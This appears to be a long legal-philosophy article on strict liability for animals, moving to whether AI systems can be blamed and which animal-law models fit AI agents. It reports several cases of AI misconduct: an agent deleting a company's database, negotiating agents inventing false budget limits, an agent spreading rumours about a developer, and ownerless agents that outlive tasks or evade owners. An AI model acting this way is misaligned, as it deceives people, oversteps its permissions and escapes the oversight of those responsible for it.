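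The Act has several defences. A keeper is not liable under section 2 if the damage was wholly the victim's fault, or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an untrained Alsatian guard dog attacked a woman who had gone into a scrapyard at night. The dog's owner would otherwise have been liable, but the woman was trespassing and knew about the dog. In *Bodey v Hall* (2011), a High Court judge found that an experienced horsewoman who went out in a pony trap had fully appreciated the risk of being thrown, although she said she had thought only of the danger of climbing on and off.

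A keeper's employees are not treated as voluntarily accepting the ordinary risks of their job. When a zoo's tiger killed the man who looked after it, his dependants could recover damages. In the Indiana case of Carol Creasy, by contrast, the dangers of her job counted against her claim.

### The bolting horses

Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from Torquay towards Exeter soon after midnight on August 29, 1996. He saw a loose horse ahead and slowed down, but a second horse that he had not seen ran into his car. He was seriously injured and the horse died. It was one of three that Dr and Mrs Henley kept near their home. Something that nobody ever identified had terrified the horses so badly that they broke through an electric fence and other barriers and fled for about a mile to the main road.

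Mirvahedy's negligence claim failed because the trial judge found the fencing adequate. Conditions (a) and (c) of the Animals Act were easily met. Any injury a panicking horse caused on a fast road was likely to be severe, and Mrs Henley, an experienced horsewoman, agreed that she knew frightened horses run away and may ignore obstacles.

The trial judge also thought, with obvious reluctance, that condition (b) was satisfied, but he dismissed the claim because he did not think the horses' panic had caused the crash. He relied on an earlier case in which an intruder had let horses out and the Court of Appeal had held that their mere presence on the road caused the collision. Hale disagreed because these horses had escaped in terror and were still behaving abnormally when they crashed into the cars "rather than the other way about".

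The appeal therefore depended on condition (b). Horses do not usually bolt, but nearly any horse will if something frightens it enough. Judges had disagreed for years about whether such behaviour satisfies that condition.

On the narrower reading, which Lord Justice Lloyd had favoured in 1985 in *Breeden v Lampard*, the characteristic must be abnormal for the species. Lloyd saw no sense in making keepers strictly liable when an animal does what any other animal of its kind would do in the same situation. He thought the phrase about particular times and circumstances was there only to block a keeper's technical argument that a horse that kicks constantly is normal because all horses kick now and then.

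The wider reading came from *Cummings v Granger*, where the judges thought a typical guard dog met the condition because Alsatians are normally fierce only in situations such as guarding a yard. On this reading, a characteristic counts if the species shows it only in special circumstances, even if every member would show it then.

The trial judge had noticed a serious objection to the wider reading. Almost any behaviour happens at a particular time and in particular circumstances, so condition (b) seems to exclude hardly anything. In the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls accepted that most dangerous behaviour would satisfy the condition, but replied that it still excluded some cases. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the injury may be severe, but the keeper is not strictly liable because the severity comes from the cow's weight, and cows are always heavy.

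The history of the Act supports the wider reading. Hale found that the Law Commission, which had proposed the reform, gave the example of a bitch that is prone to bite strangers when she has a litter. The Commission wanted the keeper to be strictly liable if he knew of this tendency, even though it is common in bitches with pups. Two Lord Chancellors had explained the bill to Parliament in similar terms.

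New Law Journal reports that the House of Lords found for Mirvahedy by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, Lord Hobhouse and Lord Walker adopted the wider reading, and Lord Slynn and Lord Scott dissented. Lord Nicholls said there were reasonable policy arguments on both sides, but that Parliament had already weighed them and the judges' task was to interpret its words. An American court applying section 23 of the Restatement would probably have reached the opposite result, because bolting in terror is not abnormal for horses.

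The Henleys knew that horses bolt when terrified, but they did not know that anything had terrified theirs that night. Hale decided that strict liability required only the first kind of knowledge, because the Act mentions only knowledge of the characteristics, though she noted that some of the Law Commission's remarks suggested that both kinds were needed. A keeper who knows the general tendency can also take extra care and buy insurance without knowing when the danger will arise.

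The majority's reading has some odd consequences. Sofia Schoultz, aged eighteen, suffered a severe brain injury in 2015 when her taxi hit a mare called Lowri on the A3 in Surrey. The owner was a keeper under the Act, although she paid someone else to look after the mare. But the High Court found that Lowri had wandered calmly out of her field and was standing still, or nearly so, when the taxi hit her. It held that the owner was not liable, because the accident was due to a large animal being where it should not have been. If Lowri had panicked, Schoultz would probably have won. Whether the horse was frightened seems a poor basis for deciding who should bear the cost of an injury, particularly when the owner could do nothing about it in either case.

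Horse owners were more worried about the cases they would lose. McNally and Mooney's *Too little, too late* reports that insurance premiums rose and equine businesses suffered after Mirvahedy's victory. Horse & Hound's *MP seeks to amend Animals Act* quotes Laurence Robertson, a Conservative MP, who called the result "punishment without blame" and proposed making reasonable care a defence. This would have made section 2(2) much more like negligence, although the burden of proof would presumably have been on the keeper rather than the victim.

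Another Conservative MP, Stephen Crabb, introduced a bill in 2008 to restore what he called the careful balance of the original Act (Hansard, 2008). It won its vote but could not proceed because fewer than forty MPs were present (Horse & Hound, *'Disappointing' end to Animals Act Private Members Bill*). The government then consulted on its own amendment. Horse & Hound's *Animals Act changes delayed by mixed response* reports that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that the Act needed clarifying, but only 37 per cent liked the proposed wording. Section 2(2) still has its original text. McNally and Mooney thought reform unnecessary because the courts had already set high standards for claimants, and Schoultz's case gives that view some support.

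### Laws that do not depend on knowledge

The Animals Act does not require knowledge when a dog kills or injures livestock. Under section 3, the keeper of a dog that kills a sheep is liable whether or not he knew that it chased sheep. A child bitten by the same dog must satisfy all three conditions in section 2(2), so in this respect the Act protects the farmer better than the child.

Most American states have removed the knowledge requirement for at least some injuries to people. Section 3342 of California's Civil Code makes a dog's owner liable for a bite in a public place, or in a private place where the victim was lawfully present, even if the dog had never been vicious before. The statute covers only bites, so a jogger who breaks a wrist when a dog knocks her over must prove negligence or satisfy the common-law rule, even if her injury is worse than a bite would have been.

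French law has a more general rule, Article 1243 of the Civil Code, which covers every kind of animal, including one that has strayed or escaped. The owner is liable, or whoever was using the animal at the time. Since a decision of 1885, neither has been able to avoid liability by proving that they took care. As with parents, the defences are *force majeure* and the victim's fault. French judges hold liable the person who had the use, direction and control of the animal, so liability can pass from a horse's owner to someone who has borrowed it, whereas under the English Act both might be liable.

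German law is stricter with keepers of pets than with keepers of working animals. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, a keeper is liable for harm that the animal does to people or property, whatever he knew and however careful he was. But if a domestic animal serves the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, he can avoid liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even if he had. Someone who keeps a horse for pleasure would therefore have to pay for an accident like Mirvahedy's, while a riding school with equally good fences might not.

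The German legislature added the exception for working animals in 1908, mainly to protect farmers. The exception is difficult to defend by pointing to keepers' ability to insure, because a business can usually buy insurance more easily than a private person and pass the cost on to its customers. The justification has to be that farmers, unlike pet owners, need their animals.

There is little sound evidence on whether strict dog-bite statutes reduce injuries. Most research on dog laws is about breed bans. Comparing states would be difficult because many bites go unrecorded, and states also differ in their leash rules and in how many dogs people keep. A useful comparison of injuries before and after California's statute would be even harder because it dates from 1931.

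The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence and strict liability both give people a reason to be careful, but that only strict liability makes them take into account the accidents that happen even when they are careful. In theory, a person thinking of buying a large dog might therefore choose a smaller one, or none, under strict liability. The effect may be weak in practice, because household insurance often pays for dog bites. Insurers could strengthen it by charging more to cover dogs that have bitten someone.

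### Why the keeper pays

The Law Commission's reasons, which Hale quoted in the Court of Appeal, were that the keeper of a dangerous animal creates a special risk and can insure against it more conveniently than the potential victim. The keeper also benefits from the animal and decides where it lives and how to restrain it. Mirvahedy had no say in whether the Henleys kept horses and could not have inspected their fence.

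Three other law reform bodies, in England, Scotland and New South Wales, had looked at the same problem between 1953 and 1970 and preferred to rely on negligence. The best argument for their view, which Nicholls mentioned, is that the ordinary risks of familiar animals are part of "the normal give and take of life". Even people who have never owned a horse benefit from living in a country where others can keep horses cheaply. The argument is more convincing for scratches and muddy coats than for a serious injury, where one person bears the harm while everybody else gets the benefit.

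The reasons for strict liability do not fit the scienter rule very well. The owner of a dog with a clean record has also chosen to keep it, enjoys its company, controls it and can insure, so these reasons favour the Californian and French rules. An owner who knows that his dog bites has been warned and can muzzle it or give it up, so it seems fairer to make him pay if he does neither. But in England, where knowing the habits of the species is enough, nearly every experienced keeper meets the knowledge requirement, so it mainly protects people who know little about their own animals.

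None of these reasons implies that the animal is to blame. Judges in older cases referred to "vicious" and "mischievous" propensities, but these words describe a danger, and Walker noted that a horse in a panic is behaving entirely naturally. Courts in earlier centuries sometimes put animals on trial, but a modern court can divide responsibility only among people. Under section 10 of the Animals Act, when a court reduces a careless victim's compensation, it treats damage for which a keeper is strictly liable as the keeper's fault. If a driver loses a fifth of his damages because he was speeding when he hit a bolting horse, the keeper pays the other four-fifths, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

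## Can an AI system itself be blamed?

Modern courts do not blame animals, but some earlier legal systems acted against the animal or object that caused the harm. Most of these actions had purposes other than blame, even though they look like precedents for blaming a machine.

### Surrender, forfeiture and trial

Under the Twelve Tables, a Roman code of about 450 BC, the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage had to hand over the animal or pay for the damage. Lawyers call the handover noxal surrender, from a Latin word for harm. Roman law gave a man the same choice when his slave, or a son under his authority, committed a wrong.

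The rule may have begun as a form of revenge. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de pauperie*, compares it with a Greek law attributed to Solon, under which the owner of a dog that bit someone had to hand over the dog, in a collar and cord, to the victim but owed no compensation. The Twelve Tables added the option of paying instead. By the second century AD, the jurist Gaius explained surrender as protecting the owner, since it would be unjust for a slave's wickedness to cost his master more than the slave was worth. Klausberger finds traces of an older belief that the animal was the wrongdoer, but no direct evidence that the early Romans held animals liable.

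Later jurists rejected that belief. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Digest or Pandects*, Ulpian says that an animal cannot be guilty of a legal wrong "because it is deficient in reason". He applied similar reasoning to people. An insane person who did damage was no more liable under the main Roman statute on wrongful damage than an animal or a tile that fell from a roof. Nor was a small child liable, though an older boy was if he was capable of wrongdoing. Some detailed rules still resemble judgments of fault. If one ram killed another, the dead ram's owner had a claim only if his own ram had not started the fight.

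Legal History Miscellany's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) explains that a deodand, in England, was an object or animal that had caused someone's death. An inquest jury identified it, and the Crown could then claim it or its value. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords said in 1845 that the money had once paid for masses for the dead person's soul. He noted that a church bell that fell and killed someone was not a deodand, because the Church had consecrated it, and he thought the practice came from a belief that the instrument of a death was accursed. Believing that an object is accursed does not imply that it failed to take care.

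By the 1840s juries were imposing large deodands on railway engines, which in effect fined the companies for fatal accidents. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes how Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846 and gave the dead person's dependants a right to compensation instead.

The medieval animal trials come closest to blame. *The art of losing*, in the European Review of Books, describes a sow in Falaise, France, that tore a child's face and arms and killed the child. In 1386 the local tribunal sentenced the sow to be mutilated in the head and forelegs and then hanged. The mutilation copied the child's injuries, as a retributive punishment might. But the Church also excommunicated insects for destroying crops, which looks more like an attempt to get rid of pests. Historians disagree about what the people at these trials believed. At most, the trials show that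 people can blame a pig, which is no evidence that the pig deserved it.

### Why some actors are exempt

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains exemption through "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are responses to the good or ill will people show one another. If a stranger accidentally treads on someone's hand, the victim has no reason to resent him, because he meant no harm. But the victim still regards the stranger as the sort of person who could deserve resentment.

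Strawson thought that young children and people with severe mental illness are exempt in a deeper way. Other people largely suspend resentment toward them and adopt an "objective attitude", trying to manage, treat or train them. A nurse may be afraid of a delirious patient who swings at her, but she does not usually take it as an insult.

This describes how people react, but explains less about which abilities a person needs in order to deserve blame. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered more exactly that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The process must let them recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and act on at least some of them. To own the process, people must have come to see themselves, usually through their upbringing, as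 the source of their actions and as fair targets of other people's reactive attitudes.

A dog that lets go of a postman's leg when its owner shouts is responding to a reason of a kind, but not to the fact that bites hurt people. The uncle in *Dunnage v Randall* could carry out a plan with a petrol can and a lighter, but was too deluded to recognise the obvious reasons against it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, neither is responsible. Responsibility on their account depends on how the process that led to the act would have responded if the reasons had been different, not on whether the person could have done otherwise in the actual situation.

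Older children fall somewhere in between. Strawson observed that children gradually become capable of the full range of human attitudes, so their parents' scolding begins as a kind of rehearsal and slowly turns into real blame. A father who tells his seven-year-old off for hitting her brother is partly blaming her for something she knew was wrong and partly teaching her how wrong it was. Blame can therefore come in degrees. Lima and Cha's account cannot allow for this because it treats everyone under age as unfree. Lord Justice Waller came closer in *Orchard v Lee* when he said that a thirteen-year-old could be culpable, but only for a very high degree of carelessness.

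### The five conditions applied to AI

Lima and Cha's five conditions for blame are moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Current AI systems clearly meet only one of them.

That one is causality. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The command that deleted PocketOS's database passes this test, as do the misplaced key and the missing confirmation step. Ulpian's falling tile would pass it too, and a tile can't be blamed, so causing harm isn't enough for blame.

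Knowledge is harder to assess. Lima and Cha wrote in 2020 that an AI does not understand its actions. That claim needs more argument now that a language model can state a rule, explain the reason for it and identify how an action broke it. The PocketOS agent did something like this after the deletion. However, the knowledge condition concerns what an agent knew when it acted, and a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not that explanation describes what led to the action.

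A more fundamental objection is that a model's words mean nothing to the model. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares language models to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading means the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken. Keshet argues that the same is true of language models because they learn statistical patterns in text and generate words by sampling from probable ones.

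But describing how a system learned does not establish what it learned. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites research finding that some models build internal representations of space, time and the state of a game board. These representations may not amount to understanding, but thermometers have nothing comparable.

Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If this means that a system's training and inputs determine its behaviour, many philosophers would reply that human behaviour may also be determined, and that people are still responsible for it. Keshet avoids this difficulty by defining freedom as acting for reasons and owning the action. He adds that randomness in a model's output does not make its actions free, since an unpredictable action is not necessarily chosen.

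An experiment by Gervais and Nay shows that current agents respond to practical reasons. In fifty trials, they told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then created obstacles such as missing software and permission errors. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, and even when it gave up, it never switched to a different goal.

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise moral reasons in a regular way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people mistake model behaviour for human traits, notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one of their own. If a model's moral verdict changes with the wording of the question, the model does not meet this requirement. This weakness is a matter of degree, and developers may reduce it. The ownership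 requirement is a bigger obstacle because nobody has shown that a model regards itself as a fair target of resentment, even though it can generate the sentence "I deserve the blame".

Moral agency is the most disputed condition. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that some hold that an artificial system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough, while others hold that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons and not merely in accordance with them. The paper argues that both sides focus too much on the system's capacities, and that what matters is whether people include it in their practice of holding one another to norms. One difficulty with this view is that the judges of Falaise included a sow in something like this way. If the sow did not deserve its sentence, being included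 in the practice cannot be enough for moral agency.

The last condition, wrongdoing, depends on the others. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. If they are right, the PocketOS agent failed at its task but did no wrong, although a human engineer who did the same thing would have done wrong.

### A different excuse from a child's

A toddler who pulls a tablecloth off a table cannot predict what will happen or give a reason not to do it, but a current AI agent may be able to do both. In Gervais and Nay's trials, some agents that could not install the software they needed switched to another programming language or wrote cryptographic functions from scratch, which few adults could do. If blame required only skill and knowledge of the rules, such a system would be a better candidate for it than most teenagers.

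A capable AI system may lack concern for the people it harms. The nearest human comparison is therefore a psychopath rather than a child, since a psychopath can plan well and recite moral rules but is unmoved by them. Writers on criminal law disagree about whether such people should be held responsible. European Review of Books cites Stephen Morse's view that someone who cannot respond to moral reasons should not be criminally responsible, and Paul Litton's opposing view that the ability to reason about means and ends is enough. Litton's view makes it harder to exempt a capable AI system on the ground that it does not care.

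Even the comparison with a psychopath has limits, because a psychopath has plans of his own and does not want to go to prison, while nobody has established that a current model has anything to lose. It has no savings or family, and it is unclear whether shutting it down would be bad for it.

Educative blame also works differently on an AI system than on a child. A seven-year-old remembers being scolded and minds her father's disapproval. A model may apologise when rebuked, but unless someone has built in a memory, it will usually begin the next conversation with no record of the exchange. Its developer can change its behaviour by retraining it, but retraining is an unusually pure form of the objective attitude, since an engineer can adjust the weights without addressing the model at all.

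A child is excused because she has not yet developed certain abilities, so her excuse weakens as she grows up. An AI system's excuse, if it has one, is that it may not be an appropriate target of blame at all, and greater skill alone would not change that. It might lose the excuse if it responded consistently to moral reasons and had some concern for others, which is why some philosophers think future systems could qualify for blame even if present ones do not.

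### Intent without guilt

Some legal scholars think courts can treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional without settling any of this. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never simply described what was in someone's mind. A man who signs a contract to sell his farm may be bound by it even if he was secretly joking, and courts attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

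- how much the system does on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- how risky the setting is

A hundred simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence illustrate the first factor. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A company that sends such an agent to negotiate could not plausibly claim that it had nothing to do with the deception.

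Gervais and Nay attribute this kind of intent to an AI system in order to hold people responsible, because otherwise every person involved can offer the system's autonomy as an excuse. They reject the idea that the machine itself is guilty. They draw support from the law on animals, which has generally dealt with goal-directed behaviour by making keepers liable rather than by finding intent in the animal. They also note that people design an AI system's objectives but not an animal's.

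The word "intent" may still confuse people. Opacity affects what anyone can prove about a system, and the riskiness of the setting depends on where the deployer put it, but neither depends on the system's purposes. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, reach a similar result more directly. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, which leaves courts free to ask whether the people behind them behaved reasonably.

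### Punishing the machine

Punishment usually expresses blame, so proposals to punish AI systems test how far the law could go in blaming them. Two artists gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market, and in 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reports that the police later returned everything except the drugs.

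The artists knew roughly what their program might buy. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable. For example, a program designed to buy supplies for college dormitories might learn from its users to buy Ecstasy, in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

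Some scholars conclude that convicting an AI system would be coherent, because courts already convict corporations and some offences require no guilty mind. A conviction could also express condemnation on the victims' behalf and make developers more careful. These scholars do not claim that the system would be morally responsible, because legal culpability can differ from moral blame.

In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction", Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch think that punishing AI systems would not be justified. It could confuse people about what AI systems are, hurt innocent people connected with the system, and encourage demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. Their argument depends partly on the rarity of "Hard AI Crimes", in which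 an AI system causes criminal harm that can't be traced to a culpable person. If these became common and serious, such changes might look less adequate, although it would still be odd to punish something that may have nothing to lose.

Gervais and Nay discuss Gabriel Hallevy, who would impose criminal liability on any entity that meets all the elements of an offence. They reply that a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame is a poor candidate for responsibility, particularly when its developer or deployer would bear the cost anyway.

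Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, defends a more permissive view, arguing that legislators can make anything legally responsible because law is a human construction. She also argues that there is no "real" agency for the law to match, even in humans. The first point is correct but concerns only legal responsibility. The second is much more controversial, and if true, it would undermine blaming people at least as much as it supported blaming machines.

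### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher starts from evidence that people who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit, and that people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that deserved punishment requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent about it. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

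Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is not enough for this kind of blame, so the gap can exist even where a victim has a good claim in tort. Whoever left PocketOS's key in the wrong file may have been careless, but few people would call that a crime. Strict liability and insurance can fill a gap in compensation fairly easily, but they do much less for a victim who wants somebody to suffer.

A believer in retribution can object that if nobody deserves punishment, nothing has gone wrong when nobody receives it. Danaher accepts this, but answers that the unsatisfied desire is dangerous in itself. It may lead people to punish scapegoats, or to lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. (He also sees an opportunity for reformers who would like to make criminal justice less retributive.)

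One way to close the gap is to hold executives responsible for their robots as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher warns that this could produce scapegoats too. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops, which he may not have known about because communications had broken down. An executive who took every reasonable precaution might have a similar complaint, though with less at stake.

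People might instead satisfy their anger by blaming the machine. This would be a mistake if the machine does not deserve blame, and it could protect people who do. Danaher cites studies suggesting that people blame robots more readily when the robots look human and do not explain what they are doing, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such robots. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, has a related worry that if AI systems were legal persons, their makers could use them to avoid liability, and a judgment against a system that owns nothing would be an empty formality. He concludes that legislators could grant legal personality to AI but should not do so now.

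Waltermann answers that the law can hold both the AI system and the people behind it responsible. She is logically right, because blaming one party does not reduce the blame another deserves. When a ten-year-old breaks a window with an air rifle that his mother left loaded, blaming him does not make her any less careless. But the mother has little to gain by exaggerating her son's guilt, whereas a company that faces lawsuits and bad publicity has an obvious interest in exaggerating its machine's guilt. In the PocketOS case, one could blame both the agent and the companies around it, but each company would have a reason to mention the agent first.

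## Do the rules for animals fit AI?

If an AI system cannot deserve blame, someone else has to answer for the harm it does. Keepers already answer for harm done by their animals, and since at least 2009 lawyers and robotics researchers have proposed treating the people behind AI the same way. Their proposals draw on different parts of animal law, and some are much stricter than others.

### What the proposals borrow

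Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009) compared semi-autonomous machines to domesticated animals. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019), they wanted a machine's owner to be liable for "negligent supervision", as the owner of a domesticated animal is. This is the mildest rule they could have taken from animal law. Under it, if a robot tractor drives through a neighbour's fence, the farmer pays only if the neighbour can show that the farmer was careless, for example by not watching the tractor or not replacing a faulty sensor.

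In 2010 Kelley and his co-authors shifted the emphasis to the difference between dangerous and safe robots. They borrowed from laws on dangerous dogs and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit dangerous robots. Such laws can prevent an injury, whereas a tort claim usually comes after one.

In a 2011 book on artificial agents, Samir Chopra and Laurence White summarized the common law's two categories of animals, with strict liability for wild animals and the scienter rule for domesticated ones. Lior (2020) quotes their summary in *AI Entities as AI Agents*.

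*Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) illustrates the difference with a pet called Fang that kills two of a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the owner pays even if Fang had always been tame, but if Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may get nothing without evidence of earlier violence. Scherer suggests that courts could treat risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. Animals are one of five models he offers, along with corporations, employees, children and prisoners. He discusses dog owners' liability again in a longer article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

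Others have focused on dogs. Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, would make the owners of self-driving cars strictly liable, because a dog and a car's computer are both property that can act independently. This is closer to California's dog-bite statute than to the common law, which requires that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, would apply the rules for dogs to businesses that use AI, so that businesses could foresee their liability and courts would have precedents to follow. But the precedents differ between American states, so a company with delivery robots in several states might face a different rule in each, as a dog owner does now.

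### Can AI be wild or domesticated?

Lior objects that nobody can reliably sort AI systems into wild and domesticated ones. An autonomous weapon is easy to classify, but a system with an innocent purpose may also behave unpredictably. Domesticated animals have been through domestication or are known to be obedient from birth, while AI systems have no comparable history or trait to set some of them apart. All of them have a human programmer and were trained for some task, so in a technological sense they are all domesticated. Lior adds that sorting them would be pointless because both categories will most likely lead to strict liability.

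Strict liability would apply sooner to AI systems classed as wild animals than to those classed as domesticated ones. Suppose a delivery robot with a clean record knocks down a pedestrian. Its owner would be strictly liable if the robot counted as wild, but probably not if it counted as domesticated. Many claims about a system's first accident would therefore depend on its category, which makes reliable classification more important.

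Unpredictability is a smaller obstacle than Lior suggests. The judge in the circus elephant case could rely on what elephants can do, without knowing how that elephant made decisions. The Animals Act also classifies a species partly by how severe the damage is likely to be, and a legislature could write a similar test for AI.

Deciding what counts as a species would be harder for AI. An elephant is heavy wherever it goes, but the same language model can write a birthday poem in one program and delete a company's records in another. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database could not have done so without the access key it found. A sensible classification would have to cover the system, its permissions and its setting, and might change whenever someone gave the system a new tool.

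Scherer's idea of rewarding a good safety record also departs from animal law, under which a tame bear still counts as a wild animal. This may be justified, since testing an AI system can provide better evidence of safety than a bear's good behavior does. However, a developer can replace a model with a new version under the same product name, and the old record may then be weak evidence of the new model's safety.

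Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would avoid the sorting by treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category of strict liability whose standard example is blasting with explosives. This would put all AI close to the wild animals. The proposal seems too broad, because it would cover a program that sorts holiday photographs. American courts also generally reserve the category for activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use, whereas more than a billion people now use AI.

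### Pomeranians, pitbulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has a newer scheme for AI agents, which he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. In a 2026 interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he rates agents on two measures. Domesticity is an agent's relationship to a responsible party, or how far people can control it. Dangerousness is how much harm it could do, so an agent with access to money is more dangerous than one without. Together the measures give four classes:

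| Class | Domesticity | Dangerousness | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | High | Low | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pitbull | High | High | AI systems used by the military |
| Fox | Low | Low | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | Low | High | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner |

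Weinstock uses "wild" differently from the common law. Captive wild animals in tort law have keepers, but Weinstock's foxes and wolves are agents without one. In his scheme, a wolf in a zoo would count as a pitbull because it has a keeper.

The owner of a Pomeranian is easy to identify, but a victim who knows whom to sue can still lose. At common law, this often happens when the dog has no history of dangerous behavior. A Canadian tribunal did hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot's error in 2024, but it applied the ordinary law of negligence and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

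Pitbulls are the best candidates for strict liability, because they can do serious harm and have an owner who can restrain and insure them. To impose it, the law would have to treat such agents like tigers or follow the dog-bite statutes, because the common law counts even a powerful dog as a domesticated animal. In Weinstock's own example, a military system, the owner is obvious, but many countries protect their governments from claims over combat, so the victim may get nothing.

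Weinstock says that someone bitten by a fox has no legal recourse. His example closely resembles the attack on the Matplotlib volunteer, but that agent had an operator, so it was more like a dog without a collar. A court could still ask whether the operator had been careless or had defamed the volunteer, if the volunteer could identify the operator. To address this problem, Weinstock suggests that a bank could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and that an online shop could let agents browse but not buy.

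The victim of a "wolf" AI bears the loss, as a hiker attacked by a wild wolf does. This class is the most worrying because the harm is large and no one has a financial reason to prevent it.

Weinstock also describes a "stray dog", an agent that is still running after its task is over. Zittrain calls deploying an agent this way "set it and forget it". The legal result should be fairly simple if records show who started the agent. That person could have set a time limit or switched the agent off, and forgetting to do so looks like ordinary negligence. French law already holds an animal's owner liable after the animal has strayed.

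### Agents without an owner

Weinstock accepts that someone who makes an agent is still responsible if that agent makes another. He expects true wolves to appear when thousands of layers of agents report to one another and nobody can connect the harm to a person's decision. Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) raised a similar possibility, that a machine that defies the person it works for may be no one's agent.

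In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that property law can supply an owner in most of these cases. If the original system can be traced, he would give its offspring to the same owner, just as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He concedes that the comparison is loose, because a copied program, unlike a newborn animal, may not depend on anyone. But the company that built the original made the more fundamental contribution. Fagan also thinks strict liability could make that company answer for what its system does, even if the company could not have foreseen losing control of it.

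An agent might be impossible to trace to an owner because the owner lost it, as people lose pets without tags, because another agent created it without identifying information, or because someone hid the connection to avoid taxes or liability. Fagan applies the rules for wild animals to these cases. Bees generally belong to the owner of the land where they settle, so an agent confined to a firm's private server should belong to the firm. A wild elk belongs to whoever captures it first, so an agent on a public cloud service should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access to it. If the agent is malicious, or costs more to capture than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

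This would give future victims someone to sue, but it would do little for people the agent had already harmed, because few people would capture an agent if they had to pay for the harm it did before. Unlike a captured elk, a captured agent may also have left copies of itself on other machines.

The rule on ownership of escaped wild animals would be a poor guide to liability for AI. An owner whose captive wild animal escapes generally loses ownership unless someone recaptures it fairly soon, and Fagan expects courts to view a long-lost AI system the same way. If a company's liability ended with its ownership, a careless company would be better off the longer its agent stayed missing. The Animals Act avoids this by treating the last keeper as the keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule for AI would mean more agents had a responsible person, though it would still depend on records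 of who launched them.

Weinstock mentions the more radical solution of letting people sue the agent itself, perhaps through some form of incorporation. Chesterman's objection to legal personality applies here too, since a judgment against an agent that owns nothing is worthless. The law would also have to require agents to hold money or insurance, and an agent that evades its owner might also evade that requirement.

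### Who is the keeper?

Most AI systems have the opposite problem, because several parties could be the keeper. A dog's owner usually trains it, decides where it lives and holds the lead. With AI, the developer, deployer and user each do part of this. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, while the developer may not have specifically foreseen them.

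Those who would hold a single party liable disagree about which one. Duffy and Hopkins choose the owner of the self-driving car. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* chooses the deployer, whether a person or a company. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues on economic grounds in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* that liability should fall mainly on the developer.

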